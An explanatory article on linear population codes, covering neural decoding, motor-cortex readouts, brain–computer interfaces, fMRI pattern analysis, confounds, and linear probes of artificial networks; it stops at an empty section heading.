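# Linear population codes in the brain and in artificial networks

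## What a linear population code is

A linear population code is a pattern of activity across many neurons from which a weighted sum recovers some quantity, such as the direction a monkey is about to reach in or the object it is looking at. Neuroscientists look for such codes by recording many neurons together, fitting a weight to each, and checking on new data how well the sum tracks the quantity. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied the same procedure to artificial neural networks, and part of the current debate about how language models store concepts is over how to interpret the results.

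Physiologists long studied one neuron at a time, plotting its firing rate against a stimulus or a movement. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) give two reasons for the shift to studying whole populations. First, equipment can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Second, many neurons in the brain's higher areas have mixed selectivity, which means that each one responds to several variables. The firing rate of one such neuron is ambiguous, but the joint pattern across many neurons can be much clearer.

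### Activity space and the linear readout

In a simple example, an animal sees either picture A or picture B, and two of its neurons respond. Neuron 1 fires on average 20 spikes per second for A and 26 for B, and neuron 2 averages 30 for A and 22 for B. On a graph with neuron 1's rate on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical, each presentation of a picture is one point. The rates vary from trial to trial, so the presentations of A form a cloud around (20, 30) and those of B form a cloud around (26, 22).

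A third neuron adds a third axis. Nobody can draw a graph with three hundred axes, but distances and angles are calculated the same way for three hundred neurons. The population activity vector, written **r** here, is the list of all the recorded firing rates at one moment. Activity space is the space with one axis per neuron.

A linear readout, or linear decoder, turns that vector into a single number:

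y = **w**·**r** + b = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + b

Each neuron has a weight, and b is a constant. With weights of 0.6 and −0.8 and b = 7, the average response to A gives y = −5 and the average response to B gives y = +5, so a sensible rule is to answer "B" whenever y is above zero. The points where y is zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line for two neurons, a plane for three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions for more. The weight vector **w** is perpendicular to the boundary, and changing b shifts the boundary without tilting it.

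For a continuous quantity such as an object's position, the experimenter drops the threshold and uses y itself as the estimate. In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) count such a readout as successful when y stays within a chosen tolerance of the true value for every recorded response. They then calculate how far random projection can reduce the dimension of the activity space before weights that meet this criterion are no longer likely to exist. The result is the number of neurons a downstream readout would need, which is easier to interpret than an error score.

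### Discriminability

The discriminability index d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a readout separates two classes. It is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of the noise, both measured along the readout.

Suppose each neuron's firing rate in the example varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second, independently of the other's. With the weights above, y also has a standard deviation of 5, and its means for A and B are 10 apart, so d′ = 10/5 = 2. If A and B are equally likely and the noise is bell-shaped and equal for both, the best threshold is midway between the means, one standard deviation from each. The share of trials on the correct side is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the readout is right on about 84% of trials. A d′ of 0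 gives 50%, which is chance, a d′ of 1 gives 69%, and a d′ of 3 gives 93%.

Neuron 1 alone would give 73% accuracy here, and neuron 2 alone 79%. Adding the two rates with equal weights would give only 56%, because one neuron's rate goes up when the other's goes down, so the sum barely changes.

Weighting has the same effect in real recordings. Adibi, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex*, recorded from the whisker area of the cortex in anaesthetised rats during vibrations of twelve amplitudes. For groups of eight neurons, using the best weights for each pair of amplitudes nearly doubled discriminability, on a measure related to d′, compared with equal weights. Using a single set of weights for all the pairs, a more realistic model of a fixed circuit, still improved it by about 55% on average across group sizes.

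### Readout weights and the coding direction

The coding direction is the direction in activity space along which mean activity changes when the variable changes. In the two-neuron example, mean activity moves from (20, 30) to (26, 22), so the coding direction is (6, −8). The weights 0.6 and −0.8 point in the same direction, but only because the noise was equal and independent. The best weights and the coding direction usually differ, and confusing them is one of the most common mistakes in interpreting a decoder.

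*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example. One measurement channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best readout of the brain signal subtracts the second channel from the first, so their weights are 1 and −1. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of brain signal would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains some.

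In their numerical example, two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel 1 differs between them. The noise in the two channels is correlated. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, with the larger weight on channel 2, which is uninformative on its own but helps cancel the noise in channel 1. From the noise figures they give, d′ is about 3.0 (93% correct) with channel 1 alone and 4.6 (99% correct) with the best weights.

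The general rule for two classes appears in Heller and David (2022), in *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy*:

**w** = Σ⁻¹Δμ, and d′² = Δμ·**w**

The coding direction, Δμ, is the difference between the class means. Σ is the noise covariance matrix, a table of how much each neuron's response varies and how much each pair varies together. Multiplying Δμ by the inverse of Σ turns the readout away from directions in which the noise is large. An analyst who has only the readout weights and the noise covariance can recover the coding direction by multiplying the weights by Σ.

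Shared noise harms discrimination most when it lies along the coding direction, because a change in activity could then come from either the stimulus or the noise. Noise that lies across that direction is much less harmful and can even make discrimination easier. In practice, Σ is hard to measure. In Heller and David's simulation of two neurons with fairly strong shared noise, estimates of d′ became reliable only at around 100 repetitions of each stimulus, more than most experiments with behaving animals can collect. With fewer repetitions, the weights fit chance patterns in the sample, and d′ comes out too high unless the analyst computes it on trials left out of the fit.

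An encoding model predicts neural activity from the stimulus or task, the reverse of a decoder. In the simplest version, each neuron's rate is a baseline plus a slope times the variable. The list of all the neurons' slopes is again the coding direction. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing artificial neural networks* that an encoding model measures how much of the activity a variable accounts for, while a decoder measures how well the activity predicts the variable, regardless of what else drives the neurons. A decoder can therefore be almost perfect for a variable that explains a tiny share of the activity.

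### Why a weighted sum

More powerful decoders exist, and they often extract more. Neuroscientists keep to weighted sums for two reasons.

A weighted sum with a threshold is a rough model of a single neuron. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* used linear decoders to separate words from pseudowords in monkey recordings, and it compares the weights to synaptic strengths and the decision boundary to a spiking threshold. If a linear readout works, one more neuron with the right inputs could in principle extract the same information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, note that neuroscientists sometimes call information in this form "explicit".

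The other reason is that a restricted decoder does less of the computation itself. The retina's output contains nearly everything an animal needs to tell a cat from a dog, since later stages can reformat this information but cannot add information about the image. A sufficiently complex decoder could therefore recognise cats from retinal activity, but the decoder would be doing the recognition. Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". They add that an overly flexible decoder can even memorise random labels.

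The weighted sum is only a convention. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that single neurons can compute nonlinear functions of their inputs. This makes the linear standard too strict, because a neuron might extract information that a weighted sum misses. They also point out that connections in the brain are sparse. The standard is too lenient in this respect, because a fitted readout may draw on every recorded cell, while a real neuron receives input from only some of them. A linear result is best taken as a measure of how accessible information is to an assumed simple readout.

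### The same measurements in artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit holds a number called its activation. The activations of one layer form a vector, just as firing rates do, and a linear readout trained on them is called a linear probe. Ivanova and colleagues trace the method to neuroscience, and several groups working on artificial networks adopted it from there around 2016.

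A linear probe resembles a downstream neuron more closely in an artificial network than in the brain. A typical layer takes weighted sums of the activations it receives and then applies a nonlinear function, and a probe takes the same kind of weighted sum. Researchers can also record every unit and change any of them. Unlike the brain, a network usually gives identical activations for identical input, so the "noise" in d′ is the variation among different inputs of the same class, such as different sentences about the same subject. The value of d′ therefore depends partly on which inputs researchers choose.

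The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. A familiar example uses word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the result is close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the hypothesis the form that most later work cites. It adds that the concepts themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from concept to activation is linear. This distinction applies equally to brains. Whether an image shows a cat is a very complicated function of its pixels, even if "cat" ends up as one direction.

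Smith's 2024 essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the claim, that networks represent some or many of the concepts they use as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all or nearly all of them that way. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. The strong form is much harder to establish, because other concepts may have no direction however many probes succeed, and one solid counterexample disproves a claim about all concepts.

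The weak form has the opposite problem, because almost nothing could refute it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data. They cite a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The result depended on how the researchers defined the variable, even though the board was the same.

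The word "direction" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the earlier definition had conflated the idea that each concept takes up a single dimension with the idea that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second idea the important one. It allows for concepts that need several dimensions, such as days of the week, which researchers have found arranged in a circle. A good probe score shows only that a weighted sum can recover the variable, and is not direct evidence for or against either idea.

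### Five separate questions

When a readout succeeds, people often say that the brain area or network "represents" the variable. Philosophers and neuroscientists dispute what that word means, so it is safer to ask which of the following questions the experiment answered.

| Question | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information present? | Any decoder, however complex, beats chance on held-out data | Whether a simple reader could extract it |
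| Is it linearly available? | A linear readout works on held-out examples, including new stimuli | Whether the same weights work in other conditions |
| Does the readout transfer? | Fit the weights in some conditions and test them in others | Whether the information affects behaviour |
| Does the system use it? | Change the activity along the relevant direction and measure behaviour | Whether it plays the same part in other tasks |
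| Is it stable? | Fix the weights and test them days or weeks later | Whether a reader in the brain adjusts to any change |

Whether neurons encode information linearly is a separate question from whether that information is used. Baker and colleagues describe a rat in a maze whose neurons might encode the texture of the walls in perfectly linear form, although the texture has no bearing on finding food. Neurons can also use information that is not linearly encoded, if they compute something more complicated than a sum of their inputs.

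Whether a decoding test shows that information is linearly available, or only that it is present, depends on the test data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider a linear decoder trained to tell particular photographs of cats from particular photographs of dogs. Tested on new recordings of responses to the same photographs, it should succeed even with signals from the retina, because it has enough weights to learn the individual images. Only a test on different cats and dogs shows whether the categories themselves are linearly available. If accuracy on that test is above chance but well short of perfect, the errors may come from the neural code or from having recorded too few neurons with too much noise, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy alone.

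## Fitting a linear readout to motor cortex

Motor cortex is the part of the cortex most directly involved in voluntary movement. Neuroscientists have fitted linear readouts to it since the 1980s, at first to study how neurons control reaching and later to let paralysed people operate computers.

Most earlier experiments had compared movements in only two opposite directions, such as pushing and pulling. In *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982) tested eight. Four monkeys slid a lightweight handle from the centre of a board to one of eight lights around it, while the researchers recorded neurons in the arm area one at a time. Of the 323 neurons active during the task, 241 changed their firing rate in an orderly way with direction. Each of these fired most for a preferred direction and gradually less for directions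 further from it. Few neurons responded to only one of the eight directions.

For about three quarters of the 241, a cosine curve described the relationship:

rate = b + m cos(θ − θₚ)

Here θ is the direction of the reach, θₚ is the neuron's preferred direction, b is its baseline rate and m is its modulation. The rate is b + m in the preferred direction, b at right angles to it, and b − m in the opposite direction. A single neuron's rate does not determine the direction of the reach, because a reach 40° to the left of the preferred direction gives the same rate as one 40° to the right.

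Cosine tuning also allows a linear readout to work. A direction θ has a horizontal component, cos θ, and a vertical component, sin θ, and the formula above is a baseline plus a weighted sum of the two. Because each neuron's rate is linear in these components, a weighted sum of the rates can recover each component if the neurons have varied preferred directions.

### The population vector

The population vector is the simplest linear readout. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate from baseline. If the rate drops below baseline, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows is the estimate.

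Suppose four neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each with a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a modulation of 10, and the monkey reaches at 30°.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Horizontal contribution | Vertical contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | +8.7 | 0 |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 | 0 | +5.0 |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | +8.7 | 0 |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | 0 | +5.0 |

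The contributions add up to 17.3 horizontally and 10 vertically, so the population vector points at 30°. Each of its two components is a linear readout. The horizontal one subtracts the 180° neuron's rate from the 0° neuron's, and the vertical one subtracts the 270° neuron's rate from the 90° neuron's.

Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, applied the method to 475 neurons from two monkeys reaching in three dimensions. The population vector was off by 14.6° on average across eight directions. In one example, it already pointed in the correct direction 160 milliseconds before the arm moved. Adding neurons made the estimate steadier up to about 150 neurons but helped little beyond that.

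The accuracy depended heavily on the rule for turning each neuron's firing rate into the length of its arrow. Across the twelve rules the researchers tried, the average error ranged from 9.8° to 34.9°. The two worst rules used unadjusted firing rates, while the other ten normalised the rates first. The 14.6° figure comes from rates predicted by the fitted cosine curves, but the best rule using recorded rates did about as well, at 13.1°. The researchers pooled neurons recorded at different times, so they could not measure any noise that the neurons shared on a given trial.

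They also showed that the population vector is exactly right if each neuron's tuning is symmetrical around its preferred direction, preferred directions cover all directions evenly, and baselines and modulations are unrelated to preferred direction. The even-coverage condition causes the most trouble in small samples.

### Least squares and the optimal linear estimator

If we remove the 270° neuron from the example, the horizontal total is still 17.3 but the vertical total falls to 5, so the population vector points at about 16° instead of 30°. The error is zero for reaches along either axis and rises to about 19° for a reach at 55°. The vector's length is also wrong, at 20 for a reach to the right but only 10 for a reach straight up, so a cursor that followed it would move half as fast upwards as to the right.

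Least squares avoids this by finding the direction that best accounts for the observed rates. Subtracting each baseline and dividing by the modulation gives normalised rates of 0.87, 0.5 and −0.87 for the three remaining neurons. If the reach has components dₓ and d_y, cosine tuning predicts dₓ, d_y and −dₓ. The values that minimise the total squared difference are dₓ = 0.87 and d_y = 0.5, which give a direction of 30°. The population vector added two measurements of the horizontal component but only one of the vertical, whereas least squares averages the two horizontal measurements.

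In general, the estimate is

**d** = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀ**z**

where **z** is the list of normalised rates and P has one row per neuron, giving its preferred direction. The term Pᵀ**z** is the population vector. Multiplying by the inverse of PᵀP corrects for how many neurons point along each axis. If preferred directions are evenly spread, the correction only changes the length of the arrow, so the population vector is a special case. Neuroscientists call this method the optimal linear estimator.

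"Optimal" here assumes that every neuron is equally noisy and that no noise is shared. A fuller version brings in the noise covariance matrix Σ, much as the best two-class readout does:

**d** = (PᵀΣ⁻¹P)⁻¹PᵀΣ⁻¹**z**

The full version is better in theory, but the experimenter has to estimate Σ from a short calibration session. Chase, Schwartz and Kass (2009), in *Bias, optimal linear estimation*, simulated 30 neurons and found that the full version gave more erratic cursor paths than the simpler methods until it had seen each of eight targets about 80 times. At one target every two seconds, that takes over 20 minutes. Their real calibration sessions used at most five presentations of each target, and when they tried the full version on a monkey, the animal gave up after several attempts.

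An intermediate version that estimated only each neuron's own noise also did poorly, with cursor paths that varied by 7.9 mm, compared with 5.5 mm for the population vector. In another session, the simplest version, which estimated no noise, roughly matched the population vector (5.0 mm against 5.2 mm). When data are limited, the version with fewer parameters is the safer choice.

All of these methods invert an encoding model, so errors in the model cause errors in decoding. Inoue, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding arm speed during reaching*, found that many neurons in motor cortex fire faster during fast movements whatever the direction, an effect the simple cosine formula leaves out. When the formula was fitted to a simulated neuron with a true baseline of 30 spikes per second, it gave a baseline of 32.5. The neuron then appeared to fire below baseline whenever the hand was still,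 and a decoder would interpret this as movement, which users of brain-controlled cursors see as drift.

Inoue and colleagues' linear remedy was direct regression, which chooses the weights that best reproduce the recorded velocity without using an encoding model. These weights can make the neurons' speed-related changes cancel out, just as a good readout cancels shared noise. In their simulations of unevenly distributed neurons, the optimal linear estimator produced curved paths that overshot some targets, while direct regression produced straight paths.

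### Kalman filters

The methods described so far estimate movement separately at each moment. Real-time systems typically count spikes in windows of about 30 milliseconds, and a neuron firing at 20 spikes per second produces less than one spike per window on average. The resulting estimates fluctuate so much that researchers usually average the counts over several windows before decoding.

A Kalman filter drops the assumption that successive moments are unrelated. It includes a model of how movement changes over time, in the simplest case that velocity now is velocity a moment ago plus a small random change. At each step it compares the rates that its last estimate would predict with the rates that actually occur, and corrects the estimate by part of the difference:

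**v**ₜ = **v**ₜ₋₁ + K(**z**ₜ − P**v**ₜ₋₁)

The gain K depends on how noisy the neurons are and how abruptly the hand tends to change velocity. For example, if the last estimate was 10 cm per second, the estimate from the current spikes alone is 20, and the filter gives the spikes a weight of 0.3, the new estimate is 13. Once K settles to a constant, the filter is still a linear readout, but of past as well as present firing rates. *Neural Decoding of Cursor Motion Using a Kalman Filter* (Wu, Black and colleagues, 2002) describes a real-time system of this kind that used about 40 neurons.

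Koyama, Chase and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of brain–computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control*, tested nine decoders on the same recordings of a monkey moving a cursor by hand. They fitted each decoder's parameters to 16 trials and measured its error on 88 others. The errors below are squared differences between the decoded and actual velocities, in hundredths of (m/s)².

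| Decoder | Error with 66 neurons | Error with 30 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Population vector | 2.33 | 3.78 |
| Optimal linear estimator | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| Kalman filter | 1.02 | 1.39 |

With 66 neurons, correcting for uneven preferred directions cut the error by 37%, and modelling the movement over time cut it by a further 30%. Allowing for nonlinear tuning and more realistic spike noise made almost no difference, and the best decoder that did so scored 1.01. Tuning in this experiment was broad enough for a cosine to describe it well. In simulations with much narrower tuning curves, the linear decoders did worse than those that allowed for nonlinear tuning.

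### Recurrent networks for handwriting and speech

A Kalman filter assumes that each neuron's rate depends in a simple way on a few known variables, such as velocity. This assumption is a poor fit for handwriting, in which the pen changes direction several times within one letter, and for speech, which involves many muscles at once. Current systems for both use recurrent neural networks or other deep networks. A recurrent network keeps an internal state, which it updates at each step by applying a nonlinear function to the previous state and the new firing rates. It can therefore learn the sequence of activity that goes with a letter or speech sound without a formula for any neuron's tuning.

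Communication with these systems has become much faster. According to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, people who typed by moving a cursor to letters on a screen averaged 39 correct characters, or about 8 words, per minute. A paralysed man who imagined writing by hand reached 90 characters, or about 18 words, per minute. Real-time decoding of his characters was 94% accurate, or over 99% with autocorrection. Bayones and colleagues put recent systems for attempted speech at roughly 62–78 words per minute; ordinary speech runs at about 90–170 words per minute.

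The best evidence on everyday use comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, which followed a man with paralysis and severely impaired speech from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys motor neurons. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute, and rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. When he attempted to say words shown on a screen, the system decoded over 99% of them correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

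Factors other than nonlinear decoding also contributed to the improvement. The move from cursor typing to handwriting changed what the user was trying to do, and the researchers who built the handwriting system think it worked well partly because written letters are easier to tell apart. Speech systems also use language models to fill in likely words, so their word accuracy reflects knowledge of the language as well as information from the cortex.

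Comparing decoders on identical data better isolates the decoder's effect. Inoue and colleagues decoded the same simulated reaches with a linear readout (direct regression) and an artificial neural network. The typical distance between a path's endpoint and the average endpoint was 1.21 cm with the linear readout and 0.80 cm with the network. The network was clearly better, but the linear readout also produced straight and accurate reaches.

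### What the user learns

Offline tests like Koyama and colleagues' use recordings of past movements. In live control, the user sees when the cursor goes the wrong way and can correct for it. With the three-neuron population vector above, aiming at 30° sends the cursor towards 16°, so a user who wants it to move towards 30° can aim at 49° instead.

Chase and colleagues found that a monkey did something very similar. They alternated its cursor control between the population vector and the optimal linear estimator, using the same 30 neurons. The monkey hit every target with both, and its paths were fairly straight. When the researchers ran the activity recorded under one decoder through the other, the paths were skewed. This suggests that the monkey had been aiming differently under each decoder to cancel that decoder's bias. The monkey did not correct the differences in speed between directions,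 although it had little reason to in this task.

In Koyama and colleagues' live sessions, the large offline gap between the population vector and the optimal linear estimator also disappeared. A decoder that modelled movement over time still did better than both, with cursor paths about 10% shorter. Users seem able to learn to compensate for a consistent bias but not for random jitter, which would explain why smoothing still helped. The researchers recalibrated the decoders at the start of each session, so these comparisons do not show how long one set of weights would keep working.

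A user can quickly learn only some mappings from neural activity to cursor movement. Bayones and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadtler and colleagues (2014) in which monkeys controlled a cursor and the researchers then changed the mapping. Neurons in motor cortex tend to vary together, so their joint activity stays mostly within a small set of patterns, which the researchers estimated from the recordings as a flat subspace of the activity space. The monkeys learned a new mapping more easily when they could control it with patterns inside the subspace than when it required patterns outside it.

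Two neurons that always fire faster or slower together illustrate the difference. If the cursor used to go right when both fired faster and now goes left, the animal can adapt by using existing patterns in a new way. If the cursor moves only when one neuron fires faster and the other slower, the animal needs a pattern it has never produced. Later experiments are consistent with this distinction. Bayones and colleagues report that Golub and colleagues (2018) found monkeys learning by attaching existing patterns to new movements, while Oby and colleagues (2019) found that entirely new patterns could appear with longer training. The subspace therefore constrains early learning but does not permanently limit what the cortex can do.

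### What motor cortex encodes

Decoders can work very well even though researchers still disagree about what neurons in motor cortex are for. One view, which the population vector made popular, is that these neurons specify the direction or velocity of the hand.

Another view is that neurons in motor cortex control muscles. In the 1960s the physiologist Edward Evarts found that these neurons vary their firing with the force a monkey exerts. More recent models derive directional tuning from the mechanics of the arm. In the model in *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again*, tuning arises because how much each muscle stretches or shortens depends on the direction of the reach. *Linking cortex and contraction* describes other models that explain firing by muscle length, shortening velocity, acceleration and force.

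In the dynamical view, the main question is how each pattern of activity produces the next, and a neuron need not represent any particular feature of the movement. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* argues that this view explains recordings better than tuning does.

These views are hard to separate because each can produce cosine tuning. Suppose a neuron drives one muscle that pulls towards 0° and, half as strongly, another that pulls towards 90°, and that the activity required of each muscle follows a cosine of reach direction θ. The neuron's firing rate then changes in proportion to 2 cos θ + sin θ, which equals 2.24 cos(θ − 27°). An experimenter would record a cosine-tuned neuron with a preferred direction of 27°, even though the neuron drives two muscles that pull in other directions.

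The same happens in a simple dynamical system. If each neuron's starting rate is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, and each later pattern of rates is a linear function of the one before, every neuron's rate remains such a sum. The neurons therefore stay cosine-tuned throughout the reach, though their preferred directions may shift. A population vector fitted to either system could recover the direction of the reach.

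In 1982, Georgopoulos and colleagues found directional tuning even before muscle activity began to change, about 80 milliseconds before the movement. This rules out feedback from the moving arm as the only source of the tuning, but the tuning could still reflect commands to muscles, which would also come before the muscles respond.

Good control of a cursor is even weaker evidence, because the experimenter decides how neural activity moves the cursor. The user only has to produce enough distinct patterns and learn when to produce each one. Chase and colleagues' monkey hit every target with a decoder that wrongly assumed evenly spread preferred directions, so the monkey's success could not have confirmed that assumption. A decoder can also pick up a signal that is not moving the arm at the time. The commentary *Cortical activity in the null space* discusses how the population vector can point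 towards a planned reach while the animal is still waiting and much of the activity has no effect on its muscles.

More informative experiments separate variables that normally go together. In an isometric task, for example, the animal pushes against something that does not move, so it produces force without movement. *Motor directional tuning across brain areas* reports that motor cortex neurons are directionally tuned in such tasks too. When researchers tested the same neurons during pushing and reaching, the preferred directions matched to varying degrees. Tuning without movement is hard to explain if the neurons encode only the hand's motion. But if they encoded only the force at the hand, their preferred directions should have matched more consistently. The results are more consistent with a mixture of signals whose proportions differ from neuron to neuron.

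## Ruling out confounds when decoding from brain scans

Doctors implant electrodes in people only for medical reasons, so most human decoding studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly. Active tissue receives extra oxygenated blood over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the resulting change in blood oxygenation, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal (Haynes and Rees, 2006, *Decoding mental states from brain activity in humans*).

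The scanner produces one number per voxel at each time point, where a voxel is a block of tissue typically about 3 mm across. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, a voxel that size contains about 40,000 neurons, according to the review *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* The population activity vector is therefore a list of voxel responses, and each entry is a blurred total over many neurons. If a voxel contains equal numbers of neurons with opposite preferences, their differences cancel in that total before anyone fits a readout.

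Scans also bring more confounds. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the decoded variable and affects the brain data. Their example is decoding a person's sex from brain structure. Men's intracranial volume is about 15% larger on average, so a readout could succeed by detecting size alone. That is fine if the only aim is accurate prediction, but not if it is to find out how the brains differ in organisation.

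### Multivoxel pattern analysis

Multivoxel pattern analysis (MVPA) means analysing the joint pattern across many voxels instead of each voxel separately. A typical decoding study goes through five steps:

1. Estimate each voxel's response to each trial or condition, allowing for the delay in blood flow.
2. Set aside one run, which is an unbroken stretch of scanning.
3. Fit a linear readout to the remaining runs.
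4. Test it on the run set aside, then repeat with each of the other runs as the test set and average the accuracies. This is leave-one-run-out cross-validation.
5. Shuffle the condition labels and repeat the analysis many times, to see what accuracies arise by chance.

Splitting training and test data by run matters because neighbouring trials are not independent. The blood response to one trial overlaps with the next, the scanner's signal drifts, and researchers often rescale each voxel by its average within the run. A readout tested on trials from its own training runs could score higher because of all these effects.

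The shuffling in step 5 is a permutation test, which is necessary because accuracy on small samples often exceeds 50% by luck. With 20 independent test trials, guessing gets 14 or more right about 6% of the time. Cross-validated accuracies are even harder to judge by formula because the folds share most of their training data. *Neural Patterns Reveal Lateral Occipital Complex Representation of Ensemble Mean Orientation* is a recent example of the standard approach, with 1,000 shuffles for each participant and region. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles matched or beat the real accuracy, the p-value would be about 0.013.

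### Decoding objects and orientations

*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) made pattern analysis popular. Six people viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. Each of the twelve runs had one 24-second block per category. The researchers estimated each category's pattern separately from the odd and even runs. They counted an identification as correct if, for example, the even-run pattern for chairs correlated better with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the one for shoes. This amounts to a linear readout whose weights are the difference between the two scaled odd-run patterns, with no correction for noise.

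The method was right in 96% of these pairwise comparisons, where chance is 50%. When it had to choose among all the categories at once, it was right 83% of the time, where chance is 12.5%.

At the time, many researchers thought that small specialised areas, such as the fusiform face area, represented particular categories. Haxby and colleagues therefore removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. Accuracy fell only to 94%, and to 92% when they also removed the neighbouring voxels. This shows that information about a category is present well outside the area that responds most to it, but not that the brain uses the information there.

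In a reanalysis of earlier data, they matched patterns for photographs with patterns for line drawings and again got 96% accuracy, which makes brightness or photographic texture an unlikely explanation. However, they selected voxels for the main analysis by how much responses differed between categories across all twelve runs, including those used for testing, so the accuracies may be slightly too high.

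Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, decoded a much finer property, the orientation of striped patterns (gratings). Four people viewed gratings at eight orientations, 22.5° apart, for 20 to 24 trials each. In monkeys, the columns of neurons that share an orientation preference are only 0.3 to 0.5 mm wide, so a 3 mm voxel should cover many of them and show almost no preference. Individual voxels were indeed poorly tuned, but a linear readout of 400 voxels from V1 and the neighbouring area V2 had typical errors of 17.9°, 21.0°, 22.2° and 31.2° in the four people. Random guessing would give 52.8°.

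The researchers then trained a readout on single gratings at 45° and 135° and tested it while people looked at both gratings superimposed, attending to one of them. The readout identified the attended grating on nearly 80% of trials, although the stimulus contained both orientations every time.

### Comparing distances between patterns

Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares activity patterns without fitting a readout. The researcher measures how much the patterns differ for every pair of stimuli, usually as one minus their correlation, and puts the results in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix. Eight object categories, for example, give 28 pairs.

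In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues consider the method most powerful for comparing systems. Researchers can't match each voxel in a person's brain to a neuron in a monkey or a unit in an artificial network, but they can show all three the same pictures and compare the tables. If pictures of houses give patterns similar to one another and unlike those for faces, the table also shows that the region distinguishes the two categories.

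The limitation comes from the same property. Rotating or reflecting all the points in activity space does not change the straight-line distances between them. In the two-neuron example from the start, picture A gives (20, 30) and picture B gives (26, 22), which are 10 apart. If the neurons swap roles, A gives (30, 20) and B gives (22, 26), which are still 10 apart. But the original readout, with weights 0.6 and −0.8 and a constant of 7, then gives +9 for A and −0.6 for B, so it gets both wrong. Correlation distances can change under some rotations, but they also stay the same when neurons or voxels swap roles.

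Two regions with identical tables may therefore distribute information among their neurons quite differently. A linear readout that works in one region will work in the other once it is rotated to match, provided the noise is rotated too, but it may fail with its original weights. Similarity analysis cannot show which neurons carry a variable, or whether one fixed readout would work for both regions.

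### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test data gets into training. Choosing voxels before splitting the data is a common cause. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 voxels of random noise and 20 trials in each of two conditions. If they keep the 100 voxels that differ most between conditions across all 40 trials, a cross-validated readout of those voxels will be almost perfect, because they used the test trials to help choose voxels that happen to separate the conditions.

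A permutation test detects bias from voxel selection only if it repeats the whole analysis, including the selection, after each shuffle of the labels. The baseline accuracy is then near 100%, which exposes the problem. Shuffling the labels only after choosing the voxels gives a baseline near 50%, which makes the false result look highly significant.

Repeated stimuli cause a different kind of leakage, because a readout can learn the individual images, as in the earlier example of cat and dog photographs. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) measured this effect in recordings of voltage from the scalp and found that every model tested had a higher average accuracy when the same stimuli appeared in both the training and test data.

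*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) examined attempts to reconstruct the image a person is seeing, and found that they can appear to succeed because the test images are visually and semantically similar to the training images. A model may only identify which familiar category the image belongs to and output something typical of it.

Pooling datasets makes the problem worse, because several may contain the same pictures. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026) uses eight fMRI datasets with 430,007 trials but only 162,839 different stimuli, an average of 2.6 trials each. The researchers split the data into training and test sets by stimulus, not by trial. They also calculated each voxel's mean and standard deviation from the training data alone and applied them unchanged to the test data.

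### Difficulty and reaction time

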